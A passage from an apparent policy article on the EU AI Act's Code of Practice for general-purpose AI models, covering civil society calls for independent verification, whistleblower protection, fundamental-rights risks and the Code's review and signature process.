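The second request is the closest to the original campaign, because the groups again want someone other than the company to check its claims, this time public authorities. That would avoid relying on evaluators who depend on the companies they test, but the AI Office would need many more than 40 safety staff. As Uuk summarises it, the letter does not address whistleblowers, near misses or the publication of safety documents.

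Civil society has also gained a more formal role. In November, the Act's Advisory Forum, which brings together commercial and non-commercial interests, elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera of CDT Europe as one of its two co-chairs. CDT Europe's main complaint about the Code was that it did not always require companies to assess risks to fundamental rights. The Commission now names threats to fundamental rights alongside weapons and loss of control in describing the risks providers must address. Rights groups can cite this description, but it does not change the Code's list of compulsory risks.

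No formal revision of the Code appears to be under way. The Commission has promised a review at least every two years, so the first is due by the summer of 2027. The European Policy Centre's review had already recommended restoring whistleblower protection at that point. In the meantime, the AI Office can issue guidance, which would be a quicker way to address questions such as what access is appropriate or when a summary is necessary. But guidance could hardly turn an example of good risk culture into a duty, so stronger protection for staff would need new text in the Code.

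Any new text would also need new signatures. The Commission will invite signatories to sign an updated version, and they can withdraw from the Code at any time. Since July 2026 the Commission has lacked the power to give a code general validity throughout the EU, so a company that disliked a restored whistleblower Commitment could decline to sign.
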